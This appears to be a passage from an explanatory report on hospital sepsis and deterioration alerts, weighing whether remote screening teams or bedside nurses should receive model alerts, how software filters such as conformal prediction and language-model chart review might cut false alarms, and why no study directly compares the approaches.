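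Sending alerts straight to bedside staff can reduce the work of reviewing them. A remote nurse may need 20 minutes to learn from the chart what the patient's own nurse already knows, and the patient's nurse can also go and look at the patient. San Diego's eight alerts a day were hardly noticeable when spread over about 140 emergency nurses. Centralising them would have meant paying someone to be available day and night.

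A nurse who gets 20 alerts a year, of which perhaps four are true, has little chance to learn what a true alert looks like. A screener at Kaiser might see 20 alerts in half a day. The bedside nurse also has other patients to care for, and participants in the alarm experiments stopped checking alarms when they had other tasks.

Bedside nurses also dismiss correct alerts. Boussina and colleagues' analysis of antibiotic timing included only patients with sepsis, yet nurses had answered for some of them that no infection was suspected. That answer silenced the alert for eight hours, twice the model's forecast window. During that time, a second nurse at San Diego who opened the same chart would see no new alert. Duke removed a similar function from Sepsis Watch.

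Response rates also limit how much a screening team can help. If San Diego's nurses considered all of the 94% of alerts they acknowledged, a remote screener would have to pass on more than 94% of the true alerts to do better, even if nurses then answered every call. In the Korean hospital, staff acted on 48% of alerts. If they acted on 80% of those a screener passed on, the screener would need to pass on more than 60% of the true ones to improve on that. A hospital can measure its own response rate before deciding whether to hire screeners.

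### Software as the second screen

Software can also do some of the filtering. San Diego's system sends no alert for patients who have already started the standard sepsis treatment or who are receiving comfort care only. These rules immediately remove alerts that a screener would otherwise close by hand.

COMPOSER also uses a method called conformal prediction to compare a patient's data with the cases used to train the model. If the data are too different from all of those cases, the software labels the patient "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk. This can happen when someone types a wrong number or the patient has an unusual illness. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the method reduced false alarms by 75%.

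That would be an excellent result for a human screener, if few true alerts were lost with the false ones. Data-entry mistakes are safe to discard once someone has corrected them, but discarding cases of unusual illness is less safe because the physicians may also be unsure what is wrong. A nurse at San Diego sees a notice only when the score is above the threshold, so an indeterminate patient presumably looks the same as a low-risk one. Hospitals could instead show that the model could not classify the patient, ideally with the value that caused the problem, so that someone could measure it again.

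Language models can answer questions about free text, so they could automate part of the chart review. After a borderline alert, a model could search the notes for a likely source of infection or a harmless explanation, and the software could then raise or lower the patient's estimated risk. The model would process every chart within seconds, so there would be no queue.

The notes would give the language model information that a model based on coded data lacks, but the two would still share some errors because both depend on what staff have noticed and written down. If a physician already suspects sepsis, the notes will probably mention infection, and the language model will pass on an alert that the physician doesn't need. It may discard the alerts that could help most, because the notes may contain no sign of infection when nobody suspects sepsis. Its measured accuracy could still be high,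 since physicians suspect sepsis in most patients who have it. A fair test would report separately how many true alerts the language model passed on before anyone had ordered cultures or antibiotics.

Staff often write notes hours after seeing a patient, so a test on old records must also exclude everything written after the moment of the alert. Running the software live without showing its decisions to bedside staff avoids this problem. San Diego did this with COMPOSER before launch. Physicians reviewed its output in real time, and the developers adjusted the model based on their reviews.

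Somebody also has to check what the software discards. This should be easier than auditing people, because software can record every decision with its reasons and rerun last year's alerts overnight. The San Diego team recalculates COMPOSER's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, monitors its input data and has agreed in advance how bad the results must be before it retrains the model. The sensitivity check would catch wrongly discarded patients only if it counts everyone who developed sepsis, including those labelled indeterminate. A human screener can mention a doubtful case to a colleague, but software won't raise one unless someone designs it to, so the hospital needs a named person who reads the list of patients the software got wrong.

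### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published study in which a hospital sent the same model's alerts to a screening team for some patients and straight to bedside staff for others. No hospital seems to have disbanded its screening team and published how its patients did afterward, either.

Stanford's original plan is the closest thing to a test of who should receive alerts. Holdsworth and colleagues intended to alert only physicians at first, then add nurses one ward at a time while keeping the same model and threshold, which would have measured what the nurses contributed. The later outcome study covered only alerts sent to both physicians and nurses.

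Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital surveillance and found none that directly compared rule-based alerts, predictive models and continuous monitoring. They were studying types of technology, but they also included five trials that compared versions of the same approach or that they could only describe in words. Judging by their titles, these trials covered topics such as how often staff calculate a warning score and whether they record vital signs on paper, not who gets the alert.

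Yin and colleagues combined two trials of predictive models and estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so the effect could be a large benefit or serious harm. In one of them, the St. Louis trial, alerts went to a rapid response nurse. In the other, clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds that had the risk display, which undermines the comparison. Yin and colleagues left CONCERN out of this estimate because it combined wards with intensive care.

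It is tempting to fill the gap by comparing results across studies. If a programme with a screening team and one without each report an effect against usual care, dividing one effect by the other gives an indirect estimate of what the team adds. Kaiser's ratio for death was 0.84:

| Direct-delivery study | Its ratio for death | Kaiser's ratio divided by it | Apparent effect of a screening team |
|---|---|---|---|
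| UC San Diego | 0.83 | 1.01 | None |
| CONCERN | 0.64 | 1.31 | 31% more deaths |

Neither answer is meaningful, because the method works only if the studies differ only in whether a team screens the alerts. Escobar and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days among ward patients who reached the alert threshold. Boussina and colleagues counted deaths in hospital among emergency patients with sepsis, and Rossetti and colleagues counted deaths as a first event among nearly everyone on the unit. The models also predict different things with different amounts of warning, and the hospitals had different staff available to respond. Any of these differences could affect deaths more than who reads the alert first.

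A before-and-after study at one hospital could measure the effect of a screening team if the hospital changed nothing else. But hospitals tend to change several things at once, as Kaiser did when it added remote nurses and Duke did when it replaced its early warning score alert. More studies from different hospitals wouldn't isolate the team's effect, because the models, patients and responses would also differ between studies.
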